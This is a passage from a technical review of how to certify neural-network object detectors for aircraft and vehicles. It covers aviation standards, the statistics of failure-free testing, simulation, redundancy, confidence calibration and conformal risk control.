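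Pai's example is a single-channel design for a minor failure, so it falls within the range that Fenn and colleagues thought might be acceptable. He argues that a single channel leads to cautious requirements because it is the weakest architecture. His argument holds for the budget the tree assigns to the detector, but not for the step from that budget to recall.

Durand and colleagues want regulators to treat a network much like a piece of hardware, testing it as a closed box and comparing its estimated failure probability with the limit. They report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient, and asks for other evidence about the model's performance. EASA's position seems the most defensible of these, because the estimate is only as accurate as the assumed mix of conditions.

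Service records can be used to test that assumption. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe an aircraft that uses a network to follow the runway centreline, with an example target of one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. They propose counting these departures and the failures that precede them, because operators may gradually relax precautions when nothing goes wrong. For a set of conditions that covers 10% of taxi operations, they allow one departure per 100,000 operations. A fleet at that limit would average one departure per million operations in those conditions alone, so it would meet the overall target only if it had none in the other 90%.

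### Where the aviation rules stand

None of this work is binding. Aviation regulators usually recognise industry standards as acceptable ways to comply with their rules, and then agree with each applicant on which ones to use. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is still writing the main standard for learned components, which it began in 2019. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

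EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. At a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting that August, the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). But the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and mid-2027 for the accompanying document on use cases. Pai says that parts of his work have informed the committee, but the draft is not public enough for him to compare the two.

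EASA is further along with regulation. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules for AI in aviation, which cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them. The proposal's guidance is in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025). Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA had not responded to them by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

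EASA also publishes a concept paper with more detailed technical guidance. Pai found that the second issue, from March 2024, does not explain how to derive a learned component's performance requirements from a safety objective, which metrics to use or what values to accept. EASA released a proposed third issue for consultation in June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. If no pilot is watching for signs, engineers can no longer use the pilot to justify a minor rating.

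The FAA's position is less clear. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, available by July 2026) describes both the FAA and EASA as still developing guidance to adapt existing standards to AI. It adds that high accuracy is not enough for certification and that developers must also establish a model's limits in rare or abnormal conditions. Applicants have not waited for a common standard, as Durand and colleagues were already using their method in 2023 to support the FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

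## How much test data an error budget requires

Once engineers have an error budget, they need test results showing that the detector stays within it. Suppose the detector fails in any one encounter with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through $n$ encounters without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If the true failure rate equals the limit $L$, a clean run of $n$ encounters has a probability of $e^{-nL}$. Engineers usually want a run so long that this probability is only 5%. Setting $e^{-nL}=0.05$ gives $n=\ln 20/L$, or

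$$n \approx \frac{3}{L}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Equivalently, $n$ trials without a failure put a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per encounter therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free encounters. A limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years of continuous driving by one car. The hypothetical budget of one failure in two million encounters takes about 6 million failure-free encounters, or 60 million hours at one encounter every ten hours.

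According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It is easy to misread as the probability that the detector meets the limit. A detector that meets the limit can also fail the test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance.

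### When failures occur during the test

A component that fails during testing may still meet the limit, but engineers then need more data to show that it does. The table gives the number of trials needed for 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed, times the limit | Encounters for a limit of 10⁻⁵ | Hours for a limit of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 300,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 474,000 | 4.7 million |
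| 2 | 6.3 | 630,000 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1,051,000 | 10.5 million |

Engineers have to choose the row before the test. If they plan for 300,000 encounters and extend the test to 474,000 only after seeing a failure, a detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The count also assumes that the detector stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that a repair can add a new fault and make the system worse by any amount. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, note that the statistical method in IEC 61508, a general safety standard, applies only if the software is exactly the same as before. Retraining a network changes most of its weights, so encounters from before retraining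 should not count.

Tests against looser limits are practical. Testing against Pai's budget of one missed sign in 5,000 takes 15,000 approaches without a failure. His figure of 26,393 samples applies to the miss rate per image. Kläs and colleagues test a stop-sign detector against a miss rate limit of 0.002 with 99.99% confidence. They require fewer than 149 misses on 100,000 images, although a detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.002 would average 200.

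### Frames and encounters

These calculations count independent trials, but successive video frames resemble each other. If a test set contains groups of $m$ frames of the same object, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two frames in a group, then $N$ frames are worth about

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Thirty frames of one pedestrian are worth 1.9 independent observations at a correlation of 0.5, and 1.1 at 0.9.

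A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 300 frames of a pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds, so a million such frames contain only about 3,300 encounters. If the detector never fails, treating each frame as a trial gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per frame. Treating each encounter as a trial gives 9 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, and only this figure can be compared with the error budget.

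Encounters can be dependent too, for example if they come from one city in one week of good weather. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) accepts miles, trips or scenarios as trials if engineers can justify assuming independence and a constant failure rate for the chosen unit. If each of the nine flights that supplied Durand and colleagues' certification images included one approach, nine approaches without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 28%.

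Labelling errors also limit what a test can show, because evaluators count a miss only if someone has labelled the object. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in 1,000 and the detector tends to overlook the same people, a test cannot confirm a miss rate of 10⁻⁵. Kläs and colleagues assume perfect labels when they first calculate their limit of 149 misses.

### Repeating the requirement for every slice

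If engineers require a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁵ in each of 100 slices, they need 300,000 failure-free encounters per slice, or 30 million in total. For a slice that makes up 0.5% of encounters, they would need 60 million ordinary encounters to collect enough examples, unless they sought them out.

Even an excellent detector would probably not pass. If its true failure rate were 10⁻⁶ in every slice, it would fail about 30 times in the 30 million encounters, and its chance of having no failures would be about one in 10¹³. If the engineers allowed up to five failures per slice, the detector would have about a 92% chance of passing all 100 tests, but they would need 105 million encounters.

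Engineers can reduce this amount by giving rare slices looser limits. Suppose the overall limit is 10⁻⁵ and a slice containing 0.5% of encounters is allowed a twentieth of it. The detector may then fail in one in 10,000 of the slice's encounters, and 30,000 failure-free examples are enough. This works only if the slices' shares add up to no more than the overall limit.

### Rates too low to test

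Two papers from 1993 set out the classical limit of statistical testing. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000.

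Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the failures they find and repair. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that frequent faults show up first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In their data, testers had run a program for 22 times its mean time to failure by its 40th failure, and for 70 times by its 130th.

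Requiring a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND applied the same statistics to automated cars and concluded that road testing would take so many miles that developers need other methods as well.

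Some reliability estimates can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Engineers could feasibly collect enough test data to verify Pai's sign detector, but not a detector whose failure alone could destroy an aircraft.

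Engineers can reduce the testing required by using what they already know about the detector. In Bayesian statistics, they state how likely they consider each failure rate before the test, then update those probabilities with the results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* uses a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of belief and assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit it.

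Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ and want to be 95% sure that it is below 10⁻⁵. The least favourable assumption is a 90% chance that the rate is 10⁻⁶ and a 10% chance that it is just above 10⁻⁵. Then 83,000 failure-free encounters are enough. If the engineers were only 50% sure at the start, they would need 327,000, which is more than the rule of three requires. Most of the reduction therefore depends on the initial belief, which needs separate evidence.

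Kaindl and Kramer hope to get such evidence from generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. They acknowledge that the available bounds are still orders of magnitude away from measured errors. The bounds also assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Simulating the encounters

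A simulator can skip the hours in which nothing happens. If an encounter lasts ten seconds, 6 million encounters take about 1.9 years on one simulator running in real time, compared with about 6,800 years of continuous driving. A hundred simulators could run them all in about a week.

Engineers can save more by simulating difficult conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If $x$ is a set of conditions, $p(x)$ its probability in use, $q(x)$ its probability in the test and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over $n$ tests is

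$$\hat p_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}f(x_i).$$

Suppose it snows on one approach in 1,000, and half of 1,000 simulated approaches have snow. Each failure in snow then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the detector fails on 50 of the 500 snowy approaches, they add 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 10⁻⁴, to the estimated failure rate. With ordinary sampling, it would take about 10,000 approaches to find one such failure.

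Durand and colleagues' search algorithm for runway detection comes from *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023). The algorithm fits a statistical model that predicts where the detector will fail, then chooses three new test points in each round: one where the model is least certain, one near the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside such a region. In 999 simulated images, the search found 571 failures, while ordinary sampling would have found about six. Weighting these failures gave the estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ mentioned earlier. On three artificial problems with known answers, the algorithm's estimates were within 1% of those answers.

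This shows that the search is efficient, but the runway estimate depends on three assumptions:

- Moss and colleagues chose the probabilities of different glide angles and distances themselves, and they say that the result depends largely on this choice.
- They varied only those two quantities, so the estimate does not cover differences in weather, time of day or runway.
- A detector may fail on simulated images and succeed on real ones, or the reverse. Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the safe test points and comparing the results.

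Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check on the simulator. They split the difference between simulated and real failure rates into the simulator's bias, the sampling error of the real tests and the sampling error of the simulated tests, which is the only one of the three that more simulation reduces.

In one illustration, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The target is at least 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, just meets the target. Running 50,000 simulated scenarios then gives a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated near-miss rate.

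That narrow interval applies to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios are consistent with any rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and simulation cannot narrow this range without separate evidence that the simulator is accurate. The check is also much weaker for rare failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain no failures, so a simulator in which the car never failed would match them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and want to add evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its developers built it.

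### Redundant sensors and common causes

Engineers can also split an untestable requirement between two sensing channels, such as the earlier pair, which each fail in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Testing each channel takes about 3,000 failure-free encounters, while showing directly that the pair fails at most once in a million encounters takes 3 million.

The saving depends on independence. Suppose 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as dense fog. With $p$ as the failure rate of each channel and $\beta$ as the common share, the probability that both fail is

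$$P=\beta p+\bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2 .$$

For $p=10^{-3}$ and $\beta=0.01$, the common cause contributes 10⁻⁵ and the independent failures 0.98 × 10⁻⁶. The total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 11 times the value for independent channels. Adding a third channel that fog also disables would only lower the total to about 10⁻⁵. Halving the share of common failures in the two-channel system would nearly halve the total.

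To show that the share is no more than 1%, engineers would have to observe about 300 failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time, by the rule of three. At one failure in 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters, as many as they would need to show directly that the pair fails at most once in 100,000.

Butler and Finelli make the same objection to running separately written versions of a program. They argue that experiments cannot establish that the versions fail independently at very low rates, and that other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. Two neural networks may share more causes of failure than two programs, because developers often train them on the same images with the same labels. A camera network and a radar with conventional software have less in common, but both can miss a pedestrian behind a van.

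Fenn and colleagues describe how aircraft designers use a backup channel. If designers can show that the two channels are sufficiently independent, they may develop one to the strictest assurance level and the other to a lower one. If the main channel is a neural network, they could develop a simpler backup to the strictest level. The system must then detect when the network is wrong, and Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that learned perception can diagnose its own errors.

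### Uncertainty in the safety argument

Engineers often carry only a measured recall into a safety argument and leave out how much data supports it. A method called subjective logic keeps both. It represents a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it,

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

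Without any data, the uncertainty is 1, and it shrinks as observations accumulate. Herd and Heinemann (2026) apply this in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* to a roadworks traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add uncertainty by hand for unknown weaknesses in the test data.

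The formula treats every cone as an independent observation. If the 2,440 observations came in groups of 30 that were nearly identical, they would count as only about 81 independent ones, and the uncertainty would be 0.024, 30 times higher. The belief is close to the probability that the detector finds a random cone, not the probability that the detector meets its requirement. For a required miss rate below 5%, the same counts would give a probability of about 93% that the detector meets the requirement if the cones were independent, but only about 50% if they came in groups of 30.

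Herd and Heinemann also update the claim while the system is running. A monitor checks ten frames at a time and counts a violation in any frame where the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Ten frames without a violation raise the belief in the claim slightly. A violation adds to the evidence against the claim and moves some belief directly to disbelief. If that shift is proportional to the belief in a violation, one violation in ten frames lowers the belief from 0.956 to about 0.88. Only adding the ten frames to the counts would leave it at 0.956.

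The penalty makes the number useful as an alarm, but the number no longer estimates a failure rate that engineers can compare with a budget. Denney and Pai's 2024 method does estimate one, using Bayesian statistics to update failure probabilities with counts from operation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also favours assigning a probability to the main claim in safety arguments about general-purpose AI models.

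Herd and Heinemann's monitor needs the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on the road. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, although a cone that stays hidden for three seconds could affect several groups in a row. Herd and Heinemann plan to model this dependence in later work.

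## Calibrated confidence as a safety property

Test data show how often a detector fails over many encounters, but on the road the vehicle must decide about each object individually. The detector's confidence score is the only information it provides about how reliable a bounding box is. If these scores were true probabilities, the vehicle could weigh the harm of ignoring a box against the harm of braking for it. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger et al., 2020) therefore calls a well-calibrated detector crucial in safety-critical uses such as finding pedestrians.

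### What calibration requires

Let $\hat p$ be a model's confidence in an answer, and let $M$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model is calibrated if

$$P(M=1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is a different property from accuracy. Suppose a network examines image patches, one in ten of which shows a pedestrian. If it assigns a probability of 0.1 to every patch, it is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell the patches apart. Another network judges 98% of the patches correctly but always reports a confidence of 0.9999, so it errs 200 times as often as its confidence implies. Such overconfidence is common. According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), the research that introduced the modern way of measuring calibration found deep networks to be systematically overconfident.

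Since accuracy has no clear meaning for detectors, Küppers and colleagues compare confidence with precision. Their definition requires the two to agree for every predicted class $y$ and every box position and size $r$:

$$P(M=1 \mid \hat p = p,\ \hat y = y,\ \hat r = r) = p.$$

A detector whose detections at 0.9 confidence are correct 90% of the time overall fails this test if only 60% of those with small boxes are correct.

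### Why average precision does not measure calibration

Average precision (AP) uses confidence only to sort the boxes. Distorting the confidence scores does not change a class's AP if its boxes stay in the same order, because the precision and recall after each box stay the same.

The first example of AP had five boxes with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. Squaring them gives 0.90, 0.81, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.09. The AP is 0.6875 in both cases, but a car that acts on boxes above 0.5 finds three of the four pedestrians before squaring and only two after. Real distortions can be larger. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names may score the same object 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another, and that mAP is robust to such shifts.

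A distortion of confidence that differs between groups of boxes can change their order, and therefore the AP. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that the expected AP is highest when boxes are ranked by their true probability of being correct. They found that the relation between confidence and precision varied with box size, so they corrected the confidences separately for small, medium and large boxes of each class. Their first attempt lowered the mAP of the detector CenterNet from 40.1 to 35.7, because it gave all boxes in a confidence range the same value and so lost their order. A version that kept the order raised mAP to 40.4. Although this gain is small, the bias it removed could matter a great deal at a fixed threshold.

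### Acting on a probability

Under the earlier rule for alarms, a vehicle should react when the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 99 for a miss, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 0.01.

Suppose ignoring a pedestrian carries a loss of 99 and braking unnecessarily a loss of 1. If a box has a true probability of 0.05 of being a pedestrian, the expected loss is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 for ignoring it and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for braking, so the vehicle should brake. If the detector scores the box at 0.005, the vehicle ignores it, and the expected loss is 4.00 higher than necessary. If instead a box with a true probability of 0.005 gets a score of 0.05, the vehicle brakes at an expected loss of 0.995 when ignoring the box would have had an expected loss of 0.495, a difference of 0.50. Underconfidence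 at the bottom of the scale therefore does eight times as much harm as overconfidence in this example, although much of the literature focuses on overconfidence.

The best argument for calibration as a safety property is that an underconfident detector can miss objects, but calibration is not always needed to prevent this. If the detector always scores a true probability of 0.05 as 0.005 and still ranks its boxes correctly, engineers can catch those boxes by lowering the threshold. One well-chosen threshold is enough as long as the consequences of misses and false alarms stay fixed. On the road they change. For example, a false alarm is more dangerous when a motorcycle is close behind, and a vehicle that adjusts its threshold to the traffic needs confidences that are accurate across the whole range. So does a tracker that combines evidence from many frames. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty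 Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, reports that calibrating a detector's outputs significantly improved tracking.

The rule also needs the probability that there is something to hit, which a calibrated detector does not quite provide. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) shows a box whose overlap with a real car, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is 0.48. With the usual matching threshold of 0.5, the box counts as wrong, so its ideal confidence is 0. A planner that treated this confidence as the probability that a car is there would drive on as if the road were clear.

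### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The version for detectors, which Küppers and colleagues named detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), uses precision:

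$$\text{D-ECE}=\sum_{n}\frac{|I(n)|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{prec}(n)-\text{conf}(n)\bigr|,$$

where $|I(n)|$ is the number of boxes in bin $n$ and $|D|$ the total number. Here is an invented example with 1,000 boxes in four bins.

| Average confidence | Boxes | Correct boxes | Precision | Gap | Gap × share of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 340 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
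| 0.45 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The D-ECE is 0.09, or 9%. The network that always answered with the base rate would get a perfect 0.

The last bin is the dangerous one, because its boxes are real four times as often as the detector claims. Many evaluations would leave it out. Küppers and colleagues discard boxes with a confidence below 0.3 before measuring calibration. Schwaiger, Henne and colleagues (2021) do the same in *From Black-box to White-box*, explaining that the many low-confidence boxes would otherwise dominate the result. Without the last bin, the D-ECE in the example falls to 7.5%. But with a threshold of 0.01, the vehicle's decision depends on exactly the boxes that this practice removes.

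Even if evaluators kept those boxes, the error that matters would barely affect D-ECE. The gap between 0.05 and 0.005 is only 0.045, so if 1% of the boxes had this error, it would add less than 0.0005 to D-ECE.

Localisation-aware ECE compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. If 80 of 100 boxes are correct and their average IoU is 0.75, the ideal confidence is 0.8 under D-ECE and 0.6 under the localisation-aware version. *Beyond Classification* (Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2023) combines both measures in one definition, in which evaluators choose whether "correct" means a yes-or-no match or a degree of overlap. Using the degree of overlap gives the planner some information about how well a box fits, but it mixes doubt about whether an object is there with doubt about its position. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that a car is certainly there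 but its box is badly placed, or that the box is well placed but there is no car half the time, and the cost rule can use only the second as a probability.

### Box size and position

Küppers and colleagues tested three detectors on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, and recalibrated them with labelled images that the detectors had not trained on. For one detector, SSD, a correction based on confidence alone reduced the overall calibration error (D-ECE) to 1.3%. When they binned the boxes by width and height as well as confidence, the error was 11.4% before the correction and 10.7% after it. The 1.3% and 10.7% figures are not comparable because they use different bins, but the small fall from 11.4% to 10.7% shows that the correction barely reduced the errors that depend on size. A correction that also used box size reduced this error to 4.7%.

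They also found that the error rose towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian about to step into the road often first appears. Schwaiger and colleagues found the same pattern for the class "person" in two detectors, and suggest that people cut off by the edge of the image are harder to detect correctly. Correcting for position removed most of the difference.

Their main result is that Faster R-CNN was reasonably well calibrated before non-maximum suppression and highly overconfident after it. Most detectors need this step because the network typically proposes many overlapping boxes for each object. Suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes its neighbours. Suppose ten boxes have a confidence of 0.8, eight on one real car and two on separate phantoms. Precision is 0.8, which matches the confidence. After suppression, one box remains on the car and both phantoms survive,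 so precision falls to 1/3 while confidence stays at 0.8. Calibrating before suppression did not help, so engineers have to check the calibration of the boxes the planner receives. The training loss also affects confidence. RetinaNet, whose loss gives less weight to easy examples, was underconfident before suppression.

### Disputes over the measure

Kuzucu and colleagues object that the usual evaluation computes D-ECE from boxes with confidence above 0.30 but AP from the 100 most confident boxes in each image, so the two scores cover different sets of boxes and neither set matches what a vehicle would act on. The cut-off can also change how detectors rank. Of the five detectors they compared, one had the worst D-ECE at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Cal-DETR, a detector trained for good calibration, beat temperature scaling, a simple correction, at 0.30 and lost to it at every other cut-off.

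A second comparison shows how much a confidence correction depends on the data used to fit it. The comparison used isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from confidence to precision.

| Detector | D-ECE | AP |
|---|---|---|
| D-DETR, uncorrected | 12.8% | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7% | 44.4 |
| D-DETR, corrected with images from another dataset | 14.2% | 44.1 |
| D-DETR, corrected with images from the same dataset | 1.3% | 44.1 |

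The correction from the wrong dataset was worse than no correction. All three versions of D-DETR had the same AP, although their D-ECE differed by a factor of more than ten.

*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) questions the use of IoU to decide whether a box is correct. It studies tiny figures of people in infrared drone images and argues that IoU fails for such small objects, and that later rescaling cannot repair a network trained on wrong labels of correctness. It instead trains the network with a similarity measure that does not depend on object size. Popordanoska and colleagues add that binned measures depend on the choice of bins, and propose a smooth estimate that needs none.

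The choice of objects to score also matters. *Towards Safe, Real-Time Systems* (2022) considers the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. The score leaves out every miss if it is computed over detections alone. If labelled objects are included as well, a detector can improve its score by adding phantom boxes with very low confidence. The paper scores only the labelled objects, which counts misses but leaves out false alarms.

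### What calibrated confidence leaves out

A detector assigns confidence only to the objects it proposes, so calibration cannot cover the objects it misses. Küppers and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating with respect to recall is impossible when only the detector's output is available. If a detector returns ten boxes for 100 pedestrians, each with a confidence of 0.9, and nine are correct, it is perfectly calibrated but has missed 91 pedestrians.

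A planner must determine whether the space ahead of the vehicle is empty, but an ordinary object detector doesn't give a probability for that. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive one from the confidences of Faster R-CNN and CenterNet. For regions of 1,000 pixels, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.99, almost the worst possible. A standard correction reduced it to 0.002, but when the size of the regions changed, the corrected models did about as badly as the uncorrected ones. The paper instead models objects as random points in the image, which gives a probability of emptiness for a region of any size.

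A detector that is well calibrated on average can also be badly calibrated in dangerous cases. Suppose it gives 10,000 boxes a score of 0.005 and 50 of them are real, so the bin is perfectly calibrated. But 500 of the boxes show possible children in poor light, and 25 of these are real, a probability of 0.05. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the vehicle should react to any box with a probability above 0.01, so it wrongly ignores all 500. Reacting to them would cause 475 false alarms, at a cost of 475, and prevent 25 misses that would have cost 2,475. The strict definition would exclude this case if its conditions included lighting and whether the object is a child, but Küppers and colleagues include only class, position and size. Adding conditions would also spread the test data over many more bins, and they already had to ignore bins with fewer than eight boxes.

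Calibration can fail when conditions change, even if the detector responds to each object as before. Suppose it correctly gives a box a confidence of 0.002 on an ordinary road. Near a school there may be ten times as many pedestrians among the same number of lookalikes, which raises the probability that such a box contains a pedestrian to about 0.02. The detector still gives the box 0.002, so the vehicle does not brake when it should.

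*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, reports that calibration often breaks in those conditions. Confidence can become too high or too low depending on the object's class, its size or the region of the image. Recalibrating is difficult without labels from the new conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews results in which recalibration improved the confidences on foggy street scenes, but the boxes were still placed less accurately than in clear weather. According to the review, the two studies it compares each tuned their thresholds once, on data from the original conditions, so neither guarantees a miss rate in new conditions.

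*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) makes the same point for smoke detection, where better-calibrated scores are useful but do not guarantee a miss rate. Calibration therefore helps a planner judge the boxes it receives, but it is weak evidence that no box the planner needs is missing.

### Conformal risk control

Engineers who mainly want to limit misses can set that limit directly. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that chooses a setting of a finished model so that an average loss stays below a chosen level. The method treats the model as a black box and does not require its confidences to be calibrated.

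Let the setting be $\lambda$, where a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. For a detector, the vehicle could act on all boxes with a confidence of at least $1-\lambda$. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ on image $i$ could be the share of its objects that the detector misses, which never rises as $\lambda$ grows. Engineers measure the losses on $n$ labelled images, called the calibration set, and choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

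$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

Here $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the calibration set, $B$ the largest possible loss (1 in this case) and $\alpha$ the permitted risk. The guarantee for the next image is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\bigr]\le\alpha,$$

with $\hat\lambda$ as the chosen setting.

With 999 images and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the average loss on the calibration set must be at most (0.05 − 0.001)/0.999, or 4.9%. If the average loss is 8.0% at a confidence threshold of 0.5, 6.1% at 0.3 and 4.8% at 0.2, engineers choosing among these three thresholds would use 0.2.

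The proof first supposes that the engineers know the loss on the next image and choose the setting using all $n+1$ images, so that the average loss is at most $\alpha$. If the next image is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss equals that average. The engineers do not actually know that loss, so the formula assumes the worst value, $B$. This can only make the setting more cautious, and more caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

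The assumption that the next image is no different in kind is called exchangeability, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same however the observations are reordered. If engineers collect the calibration images in summer and the vehicle drives in winter, the order matters and the guarantee no longer holds. Successive frames of one pedestrian also violate exchangeability, unless engineers treat the whole encounter as one observation. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to non-exchangeable data, but any such extension has to assume something about how conditions may change, because the detector could otherwise miss everything in the new conditions.

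The guarantee is also an average over the next image and the calibration set, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, so a particular vehicle with a particular threshold can exceed the limit. In a test on medical images of polyps, with a permitted miss rate of 10% and 1,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues found an average miss rate of 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were normally distributed, about 45% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%, though part of this spread comes from testing on only 781 images. An average over all images can also hide poor performance on one slice of the data, just as average calibration can.

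Using conformal risk control to limit misses does not limit false alarms, and adding false alarms to the loss can invalidate the guarantee. The combined loss falls at first as the vehicle becomes more cautious, then rises as it brakes unnecessarily more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses the basic method can exceed its risk target by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the chosen setting is stable, meaning that one more observation barely changes it.

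### Railway signals

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied the method to finding signals beside French railway lines, as a first step towards helping drivers on routes without in-cab signalling. They took 3,414 images, at least five seconds apart, from videos of 41 lines and marked 3,508 signals in them. They set the permitted risk at 10%.

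The confidence threshold stayed at 0.3, and $\lambda$ controlled how much the boxes were enlarged. The loss was the share of signals in an image that the enlarged boxes did not cover completely. This version adds a margin of the same number of pixels to every side. The enlargement is the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original area, which is roughly the factor by which width and height grow.

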